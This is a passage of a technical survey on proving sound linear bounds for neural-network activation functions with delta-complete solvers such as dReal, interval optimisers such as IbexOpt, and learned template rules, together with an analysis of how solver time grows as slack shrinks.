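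The number of variables matters most when checking bounds. The grid of 3,200 points for one variable would grow to about ten million for two variables with the same ranges and spacing. Some recurrent networks need two variables because their activation functions multiply a sigmoid of one input by a hyperbolic tangent of another.

### Which answers are possible at each slack

The largest value of g on the region is −s, where s is the slack. If s is negative, the line still crosses the curve. Therefore g(x) > 0 has a solution exactly when s < 0, and its weakened form, g(x) > −δ, has one exactly when s < δ. The solver may return unsat if s ≥ 0 and delta-sat if s < δ.

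dReal's default δ is 0.001. The table shows the rule applied to the example line, which has a violation of 0.01597 before any shift.

| Slack | Example shift | Slack in the example | Is the line sound? | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s ≤ −δ | 0 | −0.01597 | no | delta-sat |
| −δ < s < 0 | 0.0155 | −0.00047 | no | delta-sat |
| 0 < s < δ | 0.0165 | 0.00053 | yes | either |
| s > δ | 0.0175 | 0.00153 | yes | unsat |

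With a shift of 0.0155, the line is wrong by less than half the solver's tolerance of 0.001. The solver still cannot return unsat, because the line has a real counterexample. The tolerance can only cause the opposite error, in which the solver rejects a sound line.

With a shift of 0.0165, the answer depends on the method. The grid procedure, with its test adapted to an inequality, compares computed values of g with −0.0005. The true maximum of g is −0.00053 and the evaluation error can be as large as 0.000125, so rounding determines which answer the procedure returns. A search that only splits boxes, and stops when the enclosure is no wider than 0.001, returns unsat. Halving the region eleven times produces boxes 0.0022 wide. On these boxes, interval subtraction lowers the computed gap by at most 0.00045, which is less than the slack, so the search can discard every box. Both methods are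 delta-complete, and both answers are correct.

The table leaves out two borderline cases, in which the choice between strict and non-strict inequalities matters. At s = 0 the line is sound but touches the curve. The strict query g(x) > 0 has no solution, so the solver may return unsat or delta-sat. If the user writes g(x) ≥ 0 instead, the point of contact is a solution and only delta-sat is correct. An unsat answer to the non-strict query therefore proves both that the line is sound and that it never touches the curve.

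When s = δ, the largest value of g is −δ. If the constraint is weakened to g(x) > −δ, it has no solution, so the solver must return unsat. Kong and colleagues weaken both strict and non-strict inequalities to g(x) ≥ −δ, which has a solution here, so delta-sat is also correct. Only a slack greater than δ guarantees unsat under both definitions.

### An accepted bound does not depend on δ

An unsat answer guarantees the same thing for every δ, because δ doesn't appear in the definition of unsat. Suppose we raise the example line by 0.02, which leaves a slack of 0.00403. With δ = 0.1, the solver may return either unsat or delta-sat. If it returns unsat, the line lies on or above the sigmoid at every real number in [−1, 3.5], just as it would after an unsat answer with δ = 10⁻⁹. A smaller δ narrows the range of slacks at which the solver may reject a sound line.

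An unsat answer also does not show that the slack is above δ. The solver may accept a line that is only 0.00001 above the curve if its enclosures are narrow enough. Paulsen and Wang write that their tool must raise a line by δ beyond its violation so that dReal can verify it. By the definition, raising it by anything more than that guarantees an unsat answer, but raising it by less may also work. An unsat answer proves that the line is a valid bound, whatever the size of the shift.

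These guarantees depend on asking the solver for a counterexample. Its tolerance makes counterexamples easier to find, so any error the tolerance causes is a false alarm. If the user instead asks the solver to find something good, such as a sound line, the tolerance makes that requirement easier to meet, so the solver may accept an unsound line.

### False alarms

A delta-sat answer comes with a small box of values. dReal's page gives a sample query, sin(x) + cos(y) = z, with each variable between 0 and 10 and δ = 0.001. The solver returns a box less than 0.0007 wide in each direction, around x = 1.2474, y = 8.9294 and z = 0.0684. Across this box, sin(x) + cos(y) − z varies by about 0.0009, so every point satisfies the weakened equation, but almost none satisfies the original exactly. An exact solution exists, because we can choose x and y from the box and set z to sin(x) + cos(y).

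A solver can return delta-sat even when no point on the line falls below the curve. For example, with a shift of 0.0165, it may return a box around x = 0.9, where the line is 0.00054 above the curve. This is a false alarm, because the line is sound. *LLM2Cert* (2026) therefore treats a delta-sat answer as inconclusive about the original formula.

Even when the bound is false, the returned box may not contain a counterexample. With a shift of 0.0155, the curve is above the line for x between about 0.81 and 1.02, but the weakened condition holds from about 0.73 to 1.09. The solver could correctly return delta-sat with a box around 0.75, where the line is 0.0007 above the curve.

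The user can test the box by computing g with outward rounding at a point in it, such as the midpoint. If the lower end of the result is positive, the point is a real counterexample and the line is false. At x = 0.9, with a shift of 0.0155, g is about 0.00046, which refutes the line. If the result is negative, the test rules out only that point, and a counterexample may exist elsewhere.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a similar test for whole ReLU networks. Its solver uses a simplified version of the network to find an input that seems to violate the safety property, then runs the exact network on that input. It reports a counterexample only if the violation is real. Otherwise, it uses the mismatch between the two versions to decide which parts of the network to treat exactly in the next attempt. The solver of Brauße and colleagues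 adds a third answer, "sat", for a point that solves the original formula.

If the test is inconclusive, the user can rerun the query with a smaller δ, as Gao and colleagues suggest for proving theorems. With a shift of 0.0165 and δ = 0.0001, the slack is above δ and the solver must return unsat. With a shift of 0.0155, every δ leads to delta-sat, but with a smaller δ the returned box can't be as far from a real counterexample. The user can also raise the line further, which makes the bound slightly looser but easier to check.

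In other applications, a false alarm can be informative. Gao and colleagues discuss safety checks on physical systems, where delta-sat means that the system is unsafe or would become unsafe after a change of at most δ. An engineer would want to know about either. A line needs no safety margin, since it is valid even if it only just clears the curve.

The guarantees depend on the solver's method, not on the form of the query. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) presents an interface for running existing dReal scripts on α,β-CROWN by changing one line of code. The tutorial's example is the same sine and cosine query, with the same tolerance of 0.001. A user who switches solvers this way needs a separate reason to believe that the new solver's unsat answers are exact.

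### Finding and proving a line in one query

So far, the coefficients of the line have been fixed before the solver starts. Kong and colleagues extend delta-complete solving to "exists-for all" formulas, which ask for values of some variables that make a condition hold for all values of others. A user could then ask for the line itself:

find a and b such that 1.25a + b ≤ 0.78 and, for all x in [−1, 3.5], ax + b ≥ σ(x).

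The first condition limits the line's height at the midpoint, and therefore the area under the line. A solution exists because the tangent at the midpoint has a height of 0.7773 there.

The solver starts with a box of possible coefficients a and b. It looks for a line in the box and an x at which that line is below the curve. If it finds x = 0.914, for example, every acceptable line must satisfy 0.914a + b ≥ 0.7137. This condition can rule out many lines, and the solver uses it to shrink the box. It then looks for another failure, and splits the box if it stops shrinking.

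The search for failures also has a tolerance, so the solver might return an x at which the line is actually high enough. That x would rule out nothing, the cutting would stop, and the solver could return coefficients that don't come close to working. Kong and colleagues prevent this with two further tolerances, ε and δ′, where δ′ < ε < δ. They use a solver with tolerance δ′ to search for an x at which the line is too low by at least ε. Any x it returns is then a real failure, because the line there is too low by at least ε − δ′. If it returns unsat, no line in the box is too low by ε or more at any x, which is good enough for an overall tolerance of δ. In their experiments, ε was 0.99δ and δ′ was 0.98δ.

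The solver can also move each x to a nearby point where the failure is worse, so that it rules out more. This sped up solving on 21 of 24 optimisation test problems, and cut one from 0.5 seconds to 0.002.

Unsat proves that no sound line is that low at the midpoint. Delta-sat supplies a line that is only guaranteed to meet the weakened condition, ax + b ≥ σ(x) − δ, so it may be below the curve by as much as δ. To get a line that is certainly sound, the user can require ax + b ≥ σ(x) + δ, which weakens to ax + b ≥ σ(x). With δ = 0.001, a solution still exists, since the midpoint tangent raised by 0.001 has a height of 0.7783 at the midpoint. Alternatively, the user can check the returned coefficients with an ordinary counterexample query.

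The experiments by Kong and colleagues include both kinds of query. They searched for Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system is stable because they are positive away from its resting point and never increase as the system moves. Earlier work had used dReal only to check candidates found by simulation, but the new solver both found and checked three coefficients for a pendulum in 44 seconds. That query required one expression to be above 0.5 and another to be below −0.5, with δ = 0.05, so the signs were certain even after weakening. The query for a damped oscillator with varying stiffness, which took 27 seconds, required only that one expression be above zero and another below it, so its delta-sat answer by itself guarantees the conditions only to within 0.05.

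Paulsen and Wang considered finding the tightest sound line for an activation function in a single step, but found this very slow. Their tool therefore fits a line first and calls dReal only to check it.

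## How large a shift to add to a candidate bound

The shift must exceed the violation by more than δ to guarantee that dReal accepts the raised line. Increasing it further only loosens the bound.

For the sigmoid, an exact formula gives the violation, but for most activation functions a tool has to find it numerically. It can estimate the violation, add a margin and use a solver to check the raised line. Or it can use a solver that computes a proven upper limit on the violation, and raise the line by that amount.

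### Guess and check

*DiffRNN* (Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues, 2020) estimates a bound first and then checks it. The tool tries to prove that the outputs of two recurrent neural networks never differ by more than a stated amount. Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry information from each step to the next. One of the two networks is a compressed copy of the other, with its weights rounded from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

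In an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, this requires bounds on expressions such as

σ(x + d) · tanh(y + e) − σ(x) · tanh(y),

where d and e are the differences between the two networks' values. The tool bounds the expression between two constants. Since the expression always increases with e, its maximum occurs at the upper end of e's interval, which leaves three variables. The tool estimates that maximum by differential evolution, a method that keeps a population of trial points and combines them to find better ones. It then asks dReal whether the expression can exceed the estimate. If dReal doesn't return unsat, the tool adds 0.01 and asks again.

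The estimate comes from a point the search has visited, so it can't be above the true maximum, except through rounding. If it is even slightly below the maximum, the first query has a real solution and dReal must reject the bound. The tool then adds 0.01, even if the estimate was only a millionth too low. On the sigmoid line, the same procedure would produce a shift of about 0.026 for a violation of 0.016.

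These bounds were still tight enough for the tool to prove all 600 test problems on LSTMs trained to recognise human activities from phone sensors, with an allowed difference of 0.1. POPQORN, an earlier tool for single networks, proved none. On LSTMs that read images of digits, neither tool proved anything. Mohammadinejad and colleagues explain that the intervals grew too wide after two steps of the sequence, which left dReal with larger regions to search.

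The LSTM proofs were also slow. For an LSTM with three steps of 32 neurons, the paper lists an average of 15,513 seconds, compared with 28 seconds for a plain recurrent network of the same size on the same data. The LSTM figure exceeds the paper's limit of 30 minutes per problem, so it may be a total. For the plain network, the paper derives twelve cases by hand, and the tool needs no solver to bound the differences.

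### The LinSyn algorithm

LinSyn applies the same idea to lines, for any activation function that dReal can handle, and uses much smaller margins. To find an upper line, it does the following:

1. Fit a candidate line to evenly spaced samples by linear programming, as in the sigmoid example.
2. Sample the gap between the line and the function, and note the point where it is smallest.
3. From that point, run the optimiser L-BFGS-B to find a smaller gap. If the gap is negative, its size is the estimated violation.
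4. Set the shift to the estimated violation plus 10⁻⁶ plus 2δ.
5. Ask dReal whether the function exceeds the raised line anywhere in the region.
6. If the answer is unsat, return the line. Otherwise add another 10⁻⁶ to the shift and go back to step 5.

L-BFGS-B reduces the gap step by step, using the gap's slope and how that slope changed over recent steps, while keeping each input within its range. It is a local optimiser, so it stops when it finds no improvement nearby. According to Paulsen and Wang, its estimate is usually within 10⁻⁸ of the true value.

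The paper uses δ = 10⁻⁷ in its experiments. The five-decimal coefficients used so far for the sigmoid example are too coarse for this δ. With seven decimals, the line is y = 0.2043184x + 0.5110969, and its violation is 0.0159741. If the optimiser finds this value, the shift consists of the following parts.

| Part of the shift | Amount | What it allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated violation | 0.0159741 | the curve rising above the candidate |
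| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0000010 | error in the estimate |
| 2δ | 0.0000002 | the solver's tolerance |
| Total | 0.0159753 | |

The raised line is y = 0.2043184x + 0.5270722. Its slack is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, twelve times δ, so dReal is guaranteed to return unsat on the first call. Rounding a coefficient to five decimals can move the line by several times this slack, so dReal has to check the exact coefficients that the verifier will use.

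The area under the line is 3.521, compared with 3.498 for the midpoint tangent. The slack adds only 0.0000054 to that area. Almost all of the difference comes from fitting the line to four samples, which gave it the wrong slope. With a thousand samples, the shift falls to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, and most of that is margin.

### What each part of the shift does

LinSyn returns only lines that dReal has accepted, so the final bound is valid even if the numbers in the table are wrong. Those numbers determine how many dReal calls LinSyn needs and how loose the final line is.

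Raising the line by the estimated violation makes it sound, or nearly sound. The extra 10⁻⁶ covers the shortfall if the estimate is slightly too low. If the estimate is exact, the line is already sound, and the extra 10⁻⁶ only makes it easier to accept.

Suppose the optimiser underestimates the violation by some error. With δ = 10⁻⁷, there are three ranges to consider:

- If the error is below 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, the slack is still greater than δ and dReal must accept the line.
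- If it is between 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, the line is sound but dReal may reject it.
- If it is above 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, the line is false and dReal must reject it.

The usual error of 10⁻⁸ is about a hundred times smaller than the first limit.

The 2δ term is added only so that the solver accepts the bound. Any slack above δ is enough, so the second δ is a safety margin. At δ = 10⁻⁷ the term is hardly necessary, because the allowance for estimation error already provides about 10δ of slack.

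The 2δ term matters much more when δ is large. With dReal's default δ of 0.001 and no 2δ term, the first slack would be 10⁻⁶, and dReal could reject the line even though it is sound. LinSyn would then raise the slack by 10⁻⁶ at a time and might need about a thousand calls to dReal before the slack exceeded δ. Adding 2δ at the start avoids those calls but leaves a slack of about 0.002.

Each retry may turn a false line into a sound one, or give a sound line enough slack for dReal to accept it.

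### When the optimiser stops in the wrong place

A local optimiser can miss the largest violation. For the sigmoid line, the gap between line and curve is smallest at x = 0.914, but it also has a local minimum at the left end of the interval, x = −1. The gap there is 0.0378, and it grows slightly to the right before falling.

If L-BFGS-B started at x = −1, it would stop there immediately, at a point where the line is 0.0378 above the curve. LinSyn would treat this gap as a negative violation and lower the line by almost 0.0378, leaving it 0.0538 too low at x = 0.914. dReal would reject the line, and because each retry raises it by only 10⁻⁶, LinSyn would need about 53,800 more calls to reach a sound one.

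A bad local minimum therefore costs time, but it can't produce a false bound.

Step 2 makes this unlikely. If the tool checks the gap at the original four samples, it finds the smallest value, zero, at x = 0.25 and x = 1.5. Moving downhill from either point leads to x = 0.914. Paulsen and Wang also argue that activation functions typically have few local minima, so the gap should have few too. The risk is greater with two or more inputs, where evenly spaced samples leave larger areas unexplored.

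A tool could also recover faster by using the box that dReal returns with a delta-sat answer. In the example, every point in that box would lie to the right of the false minimum, on one of the slopes leading down to 0.914. Restarting the optimiser from a point in the box would find the true violation, so one large step would replace thousands of small ones.

### Which end of the enclosure matters

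The LinSyn paper contains a slip in its description of how dReal checks a line. It writes the weakened search for a counterexample as

gap between the raised line and the function ≤ δ.

It then describes dReal as computing an upper bound on the gap over a box, and concluding that the box has no solution if this upper bound is less than δ. That is the wrong way round. If the upper bound is below δ, then every point in the box satisfies the condition. To rule out all of them, the lower end of the enclosure must be greater than δ. (For the original condition, before weakening, it only has to be greater than zero.)

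For the unshifted sigmoid candidate on [0.90, 0.91], the line lies between 0.69499 and 0.69703 and the sigmoid between 0.71095 and 0.71300. Interval subtraction puts the line minus the sigmoid between −0.01801 and −0.01392. The upper end is below any positive δ, so the rule as printed would discard the box. Every point in the box is a real counterexample, so a solver that followed this rule could certify an invalid bound.

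The slip affects only the paper's explanation, because LinSyn calls dReal as an existing program, and dReal's pruning doesn't follow the printed rule. But anyone writing their own checker from the paper's description would need to correct the rule.

### Computing a limit on the violation

An interval-based global optimiser can replace both the estimate and the check. IbexOpt, which comes with the IBEX library, looks for the minimum of a function over a region. To find the largest violation, a tool uses IbexOpt to minimise the line minus the curve, then reverses the sign of the result.

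The Ibex manual explains that IbexOpt keeps both the best value it has found at an actual point and a limit that no point can beat. The true minimum lies between them. For a violation, these values give an amount by which the line definitely fails somewhere and a larger amount that the failure can't exceed.

The search on the sigmoid candidate could begin at the midpoint, 1.25. The curve there is 0.0108 above the line, so the largest violation is at least that much. On the whole interval, the sigmoid is at most 0.9707 and the line is at least 0.3068, so the largest violation is at most 0.664.

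Splitting the interval into smaller boxes narrows the gap between these numbers, and the search discards any box that can't contain the largest violation. Near x = 0.914, the upper limit falls to about 0.0180 with boxes of width 0.01 and to about 0.0162 with boxes of width 0.001.

IbexOpt, described in *Inner Regions and Interval Linearizations for Global Optimization* (Trombettoni, Araya and colleagues, 2011), has faster methods than plain interval subtraction. It always processes the box with the lowest lower bound next, since that box could contain the minimum. On each box, it encloses the functions' derivatives, uses them to construct linear lower bounds, and then solves a linear program. IbexOpt therefore checks linear bounds partly by constructing other linear bounds, which need no separate proof because it derives them from intervals.

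Standard linear-programming software doesn't round outwards, so the minimum it computes could be slightly too high. Trombettoni and colleagues correct this minimum with interval arithmetic, which gives a lower bound that holds despite rounding errors.

IbexOpt stops searching when the two numbers are close enough, which by default means a relative precision of 10⁻³ or an absolute precision of 10⁻⁷. In the manual's first example, it stops with the minimum between −310.31 and −310.00, which meets only the relative target. On the sigmoid line, the same relative target allows a difference of about 0.000016. The computed shift could therefore be as large as 0.01599, with thirteen times as much slack as LinSyn leaves. A stricter setting would reduce the slack but lengthen the search.

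The tool must shift the line by the limit on the violation. If it shifted the line only by the violation found at an actual point, the bound could still be wrong by up to the difference between the two numbers.

A limit obtained this way needs no retries and no allowance for a solver's tolerance. It is also valid if the search stops early, because at every stage it covers all the boxes still open. An unfinished search gives a looser bound, whereas an unfinished dReal check gives no usable result.

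### One rule for every interval

LinSyn repeats its procedure for every neuron because each has a different interval [l, u]. Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations*, avoid this repetition by constructing a rule that turns any l and u into a line. IbexOpt then puts an upper bound on the rule's violation once, before the verifier runs on any network.

At that stage, nobody knows which intervals the networks will produce, so the proof has to cover every interval within a chosen range, which is [−10, 10] in the paper's experiments. Otherwise, the verifier could later use a line that nobody had proved to be a valid bound. A counterexample to the rule consists of the ends l and u of an interval and a point x between them where the function is above the line for [l, u].

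The rule uses two templates for an upper line y = ax + b. The two-point template joins the function's values at the ends of the interval:

a = (σ(u) − σ(l)) / (u − l), b = σ(l) − a·l + ε.

The tangent-line template touches the function at a point t, which depends on the interval:

a = σ′(t), b = σ(t) − a·t + ε, where t = g(l, u).

Here σ is any activation function, σ′ is its slope, and ε is a constant shift. The first template suits intervals where the function bends upwards, as Swish does around zero, and the second suits intervals where it bends downwards.

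No single template works well everywhere, so the method divides the possible pairs (l, u) into an 80 × 80 grid of squares with sides of 0.25. Of these 6,400 squares, 3,240 contain valid intervals, where l is below u. Each square has its own template and its own ε. To choose the template, the method samples intervals from the square and looks for points where the chord fails. If it finds no failure for more than half of the intervals, it uses the two-point template. A poor choice makes the bound looser, but the later proof corrects for it.

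### The learned tangent point

For the tangent-line template, the method learns a function g that predicts where the line should touch the curve. To get training examples, it samples intervals from the square and solves the same kind of linear program as LinSyn. It then looks for a tangent with the same slope as the resulting line. If their intercepts are within 0.01 of each other, the tangent's touching point becomes a training example.

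The method then trains two models to predict t from l and u: a linear formula, t = c₁l + c₂u + c₃, and a ReLU network with 50 hidden neurons. It keeps the one with the smaller average error.

Predicting the touching point t is easier than predicting the coefficients a and b directly. For the sigmoid on intervals to the right of zero, for example, the best t is the midpoint (l + u)/2, which is linear in l and u, while the slope at that point is nonlinear in them.

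Small prediction errors are often harmless. If g returns 1.2 instead of 1.25 for the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5], the tangent is still a sound bound and is only 0.00012 higher at the midpoint than the tangent at 1.25. Larger errors can make the bound unsound. If g returns 0.4, the tangent passes 0.0066 below the curve at x = −1.

The constant ε corrects such errors. For each square, the method first sets ε to zero and uses IbexOpt to compute a limit on the violation over all valid combinations of l, u and x, then sets ε to that limit. If the rule gave t = 0.4 for even one interval in the square, ε would have to be at least 0.0066, and the lines for all the other intervals in the square would rise by the same amount.

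Smaller squares would better contain the effect of one bad interval, but halving their sides would quadruple their number. Even perfect tangents get a small shift. Their true violation is zero because they touch the curve, but IbexOpt can only prove an upper limit slightly above zero.

When the verifier later needs a line, it rounds l down and u up to multiples of 0.25 to identify the square. For [−0.9, 3.4], this gives −1 and 3.5. The verifier then looks up that square's template and computes a and b from the original l and u, without calling a solver.

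### Where the proof does not apply

The two-point template causes a problem when l and u are close together, because its slope is then one small difference divided by another. The true ratio approaches the slope of the curve, but interval arithmetic treats the numerator and denominator as unrelated.

For the sigmoid, suppose l and u both lie between 1 and 1.25. The numerator lies in [−0.046, 0.046] and the denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the enclosure of the slope is infinite, even though the true slope never exceeds 0.197. Splitting the square doesn't help, because some pieces still contain pairs with l almost equal to u. IbexOpt would report that the violation is unbounded.

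*Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations* solves this by requiring u − l to be greater than 0.01, so the proof doesn't cover narrower intervals. A verifier can handle a narrower interval by first widening it to slightly more than 0.01, because a line that is sound on the wider interval is also sound on the narrower one.

The proof also doesn't cover intervals that extend beyond [−10, 10]. For these, the tool falls back on dReal's interval propagation, which bounds the function piece by piece and returns a range of values. This range is sound but can be very loose. On [8, 12], for example, Swish is almost equal to x, but the fallback gives only two horizontal lines, at about 8 and 12. A network that often produces such large values would lose much of the method's benefit.

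### How well the templates work

Paulsen and Wang's experiments used five activation functions: Swish, GELU, Mish, LiSHT (x · tanh(x)) and AtanSq (arctan(x)² − x). For each function, they trained one network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and another on CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs. The MNIST networks had 2,608 hidden neurons and the CIFAR networks had 5,376.

They took 100 random test images for each network and removed those the network misclassified. For the rest, they tried to prove that the label stays the same when each input value changes by up to 8/255 for digits, or 1/255 for photographs. They compared against AutoLiRPA, which bounds each function piece by piece.

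| Network | AutoLiRPA, certified | Templates, certified | Size of output box, templates ÷ AutoLiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Swish | 34% | 74% | 0.59 |
| MNIST, GELU | 1% | 70% | 0.22 |
| MNIST, Mish | 0% | 28% | 0.29 |
| MNIST, LiSHT | 0% | 11% | 0.32 |
| MNIST, AtanSq | not supported | 16% | – |
| CIFAR, Swish | 3% | 35% | 0.42 |
| CIFAR, GELU | 0% | 29% | 0.21 |
| CIFAR, Mish | 0% | 29% | 0.17 |
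| CIFAR, LiSHT | 0% | 0% | 0.09 |
| CIFAR, AtanSq | not supported | 22% | – |

The templates certified more images in every comparison except LiSHT on photographs, where neither method certified any. GELU benefited most. Its formula has many parts, and AutoLiRPA loses some precision at each one.

The paper defines the size of the output box as its volume, and these networks have ten outputs. If the last column gives ratios of ten-dimensional volumes, a value of 0.21 could mean that each side is only about 14% shorter. The number of certified images is a better guide to the practical difference.

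Verification took 195 to 419 seconds per network with the templates and 15 to 1,217 seconds with AutoLiRPA. According to the paper, these times should not be compared directly, because AutoLiRPA relies heavily on parallel computation and the template code did not. The templates were still faster on all the GELU networks, where AutoLiRPA must bound many separate parts.

The preparation took much longer, though it happens only once per activation function.

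| Function | Choosing templates | Learning | Proof | Squares using two-point template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | 81 s | 1,762 s | 20,815 s | 45% |
| GELU | 104 s | 2,113 s | 45,504 s | 57% |
| Mish | 96 s | 2,052 s | 38,156 s | 45% |
| LiSHT | 83 s | 1,650 s | 61,910 s | 46% |
| AtanSq | 85 s | 1,701 s | 18,251 s | 38% |

These are total processor times. All the steps can run in parallel, so the proofs took roughly 40 minutes to two hours on the paper's eight-core machine. The proofs account for more than 90% of the preparation time for every function. The software and instructions for repeating the experiments are in *Artifact* (2022).

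### One proof per line, or one proof beforehand

LinSyn fits each line to a single interval, so it needs very little slack, but on the digit networks this requires at least 5,216 calls to dReal per image. The template method makes no solver calls for intervals within its range. However, each ε must cover the worst interval in its square, so most other intervals get more slack than they need.

In practice, the shared shift reduced precision only slightly. Both papers report the same AutoLiRPA results on the Swish and GELU networks, so their own results are comparable. LinSyn certified 76% and 72% of the digit images, against 74% and 70% with templates. On the photographs, it certified 35% and 31%, against 35% and 29%. The shared shift may not explain even this small difference, since the learned tangent points are also less exact than a line fitted to each interval.

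Which method is faster overall depends on how often the user will need the same activation function. On the Swish digit network, LinSyn took 796 seconds and the templates took 195, about 600 fewer. Preparing the Swish templates takes about 47 minutes on eight cores, so they would save time overall after roughly five such test runs. This estimate is rough because the two papers used different computers and LinSyn ran on several threads. For a single network with an unusual activation function, guess and check is likely to be quicker. For a widely used function such as GELU, many users could share one set of proved templates.

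The method a tool uses to find the shift also doesn't determine when it must do the proof. The tool could run IbexOpt on each line as needed to get a guaranteed limit without building templates. This would again require one solver run per line, but each run would search only over x, while the template proof searches over l, u and x together.

*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) describes a system that also proves its bounding rules beforehand, but replaces a false rule instead of repairing it with a shift. A language model writes the rule, and a checker based on the SMT solver Z3 tries to prove it for all possible input intervals. If the rule is false, the system gives the model a counterexample and a score for how far the rule is from being sound. The model then writes a new rule, and the process repeats until one passes or the system reaches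 its limit on attempts.

One of the paper's examples is HardSigmoid, which rises linearly between −3 and 3 and is constant outside that range. Gu and colleagues chose it because they knew of no published rule of the required type that was sound for every interval. Z3 can reason exactly about piecewise linear functions, so a correct rule needs no slack to pass.

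## How solver time grows as slack shrinks

An interval solver takes longer to prove that a line bounds a function when the line has less slack. For a line above the sigmoid, reducing the slack by a factor of 100 multiplies the estimated number of boxes the solver must check by 10. For a function of two inputs, the same reduction multiplies the estimate by 100. Enclosures that use the function's slope avoid most of this growth.

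### Counting boxes for the sigmoid line

The shifted example line comes closest to the sigmoid at x = 0.914, where both have the slope a = 0.20432. Because the sigmoid bends downwards there, the gap widens on both sides. At a distance t from that point, the gap is about

s + κt²/2,

where s is the slack and κ = 0.0873 is the size of the sigmoid's second derivative at x = 0.914.

On a box of width w, interval subtraction lowers the computed gap by about aw, the amount the line rises across the box. The search can discard the box only if aw is less than the true gap, so w must be less than the gap divided by a. At the closest point, the gap is s, so w must be less than s/a. Farther from that point, the gap is larger and the boxes can be wider.

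To estimate how many boxes cover the region, we divide each short stretch by the width allowed there and add up the results:

N ≈ ∫ a / (s + κt²/2) dt = πa√(2/(κs)) ≈ 3.07/√s.

The integral runs over the whole real line, but restricting it to [−1, 3.5] changes the count by only a few boxes.

| Slack | Widest box allowed at the closest point | Estimated boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00403 (shift of 0.02) | 0.020 | 48 |
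| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00049 | 307 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ (LinSyn's slack) | 0.0000059 | 2,800 |

If every box were as narrow as the narrowest one, the search in the last row would need about 770,000 boxes. It avoids this by using narrow boxes only where the gap is small. With a slack of 10⁻⁴, half the boxes lie within 0.048 of x = 0.914, a region that covers about 2% of the interval.

These figures are estimates for plain interval evaluation with ideally sized boxes, not measurements of dReal. A search that can only halve its boxes often has to use narrower ones than necessary. By the same reasoning, such a search would need about 450 boxes at a slack of 10⁻⁴, and would also have to examine the larger boxes it split along the way.

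dReal also contracts boxes, but the simple contraction used earlier on this line doesn't change the growth. Each pass moves the right end of the interval by the gap divided by a, which is exactly the width of one box in the estimate. As the slack shrinks, the solver needs more passes instead of more boxes.

### More inputs and other shapes

With d inputs, the number of boxes grows as s^(−d/2) as the slack s shrinks. The part of the region where the gap is below 2s has radius proportional to √s, and the boxes there must have width proportional to s. Each dimension therefore multiplies the number of boxes by a factor proportional to √s/s, or 1/√s.

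This calculation assumes that the function curves away from its bound on every side of a single closest point. If the closest point is at the end of an interval and the gap grows steadily from there, the count grows only with the logarithm of 1/s. This happens with a chord that meets the curve at both ends, so a chord takes less solver time to prove than a tangent with the same slack.

Proving a bound takes much more computation when the curve runs parallel to it. On [6, 8], for instance, GELU differs from x by less than 10⁻⁸, so the gap between GELU and the line y = x + 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ is almost equally small everywhere. Plain interval evaluation would need about 1.7 million boxes to prove that bound.

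### Using the slope

The mean value form avoids subtracting one wide range from another. It evaluates the gap G at the middle of the box, c, and encloses the slope of the gap, G′, over the whole box X:

G(X) lies in G(c) + G′(X) · (X − c).

The line and the sigmoid have almost the same slope near x = 0.914, so G′ is close to zero there. On a box of width w centred at that point, the loss is about κw²/4, compared with aw for plain subtraction. Setting the loss equal to the slack s gives a width of 2√(s/κ). With a slack of 10⁻⁴, the width is 0.068, nearly 140 times what plain subtraction allows.

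Further from the closest point, the allowed box width grows in proportion to the distance, so each box is about twice as wide as the previous one. Covering the whole region takes roughly 12 boxes at a slack of 10⁻⁴ and 18 at 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Cutting the slack to a tenth adds about three boxes, whereas with plain evaluation it more than triples the number of boxes.

These numbers are for a tight enclosure of the slope. The sigmoid's slope is p(1 − p), where p is the sigmoid's value. Rewriting this as 1/4 − (p − 1/2)² reduces the two occurrences of p to one and gives the exact range. Each box takes more work than with plain evaluation, but the saving is large when the slack is small. On the GELU example, a single box would be enough.

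### The cluster problem

Researchers in global optimisation met the same difficulty decades ago and call it the cluster problem. A program searching for a function's minimum can quickly discard boxes where the function is clearly higher, but it may be left with many tiny boxes around the minimum.

Kearfott and Du analyse the one-variable case in *The Cluster Problem in Global Optimization*. They minimised (x − 1)² on [0, 2], splitting boxes down to a chosen width and counting those left. When they evaluated the formula with plain interval arithmetic, reducing the width from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷ increased the count from 22 to 8,192. With the mean value form, the count stayed at 6. A Taylor form, which also uses the second derivative, left 2. When they started the interval at 1.01, the minimum was at that endpoint, where the function is already rising, and even plain evaluation levelled off at 51 boxes.

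The number of these boxes grows as one over the square root of the box width. In a proof, a slack of s requires boxes as narrow as s/a, so the number grows as one over the square root of the slack, as in the sigmoid estimate.

The explanation depends on an enclosure's convergence order. Halving the width of a box halves the enclosure's error if the order is 1, as for plain interval evaluation, and cuts it to a quarter if the order is 2, as for the mean value form. According to *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (2020), the computation needed to find a minimum to within ε is generally polynomial in 1/ε for order 1 and proportional to log(1/ε) for order 2.

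In *The cluster problem revisited*, Wechsung, Schaber and Barton (2013) get the same result as the slack estimate for several variables. With order 1 and n variables, the number of boxes grows as (1/ε)^(n/2). With order 2, they find that the number doesn't depend on ε. This is consistent with logarithmic growth because they count only the boxes needed to cover the points within ε of the minimum. A complete search also has to discard the boxes further out, and their number grows logarithmically.

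A solver using enclosures of order 2 may still be slow when there are many variables. The error of such an enclosure is at most Kw² for some constant K. Wechsung and colleagues bound the number of boxes by comparing K with λ, the function's smallest curvature at the minimum. With ten variables, their bound is 1 if K is at most λ/8, 21 if K is at most λ/4, and 201 if K is at most 3λ/8. When K exceeds 9λ/4, the bound grows exponentially with the number of variables. This matters little for activation functions with one or two inputs.

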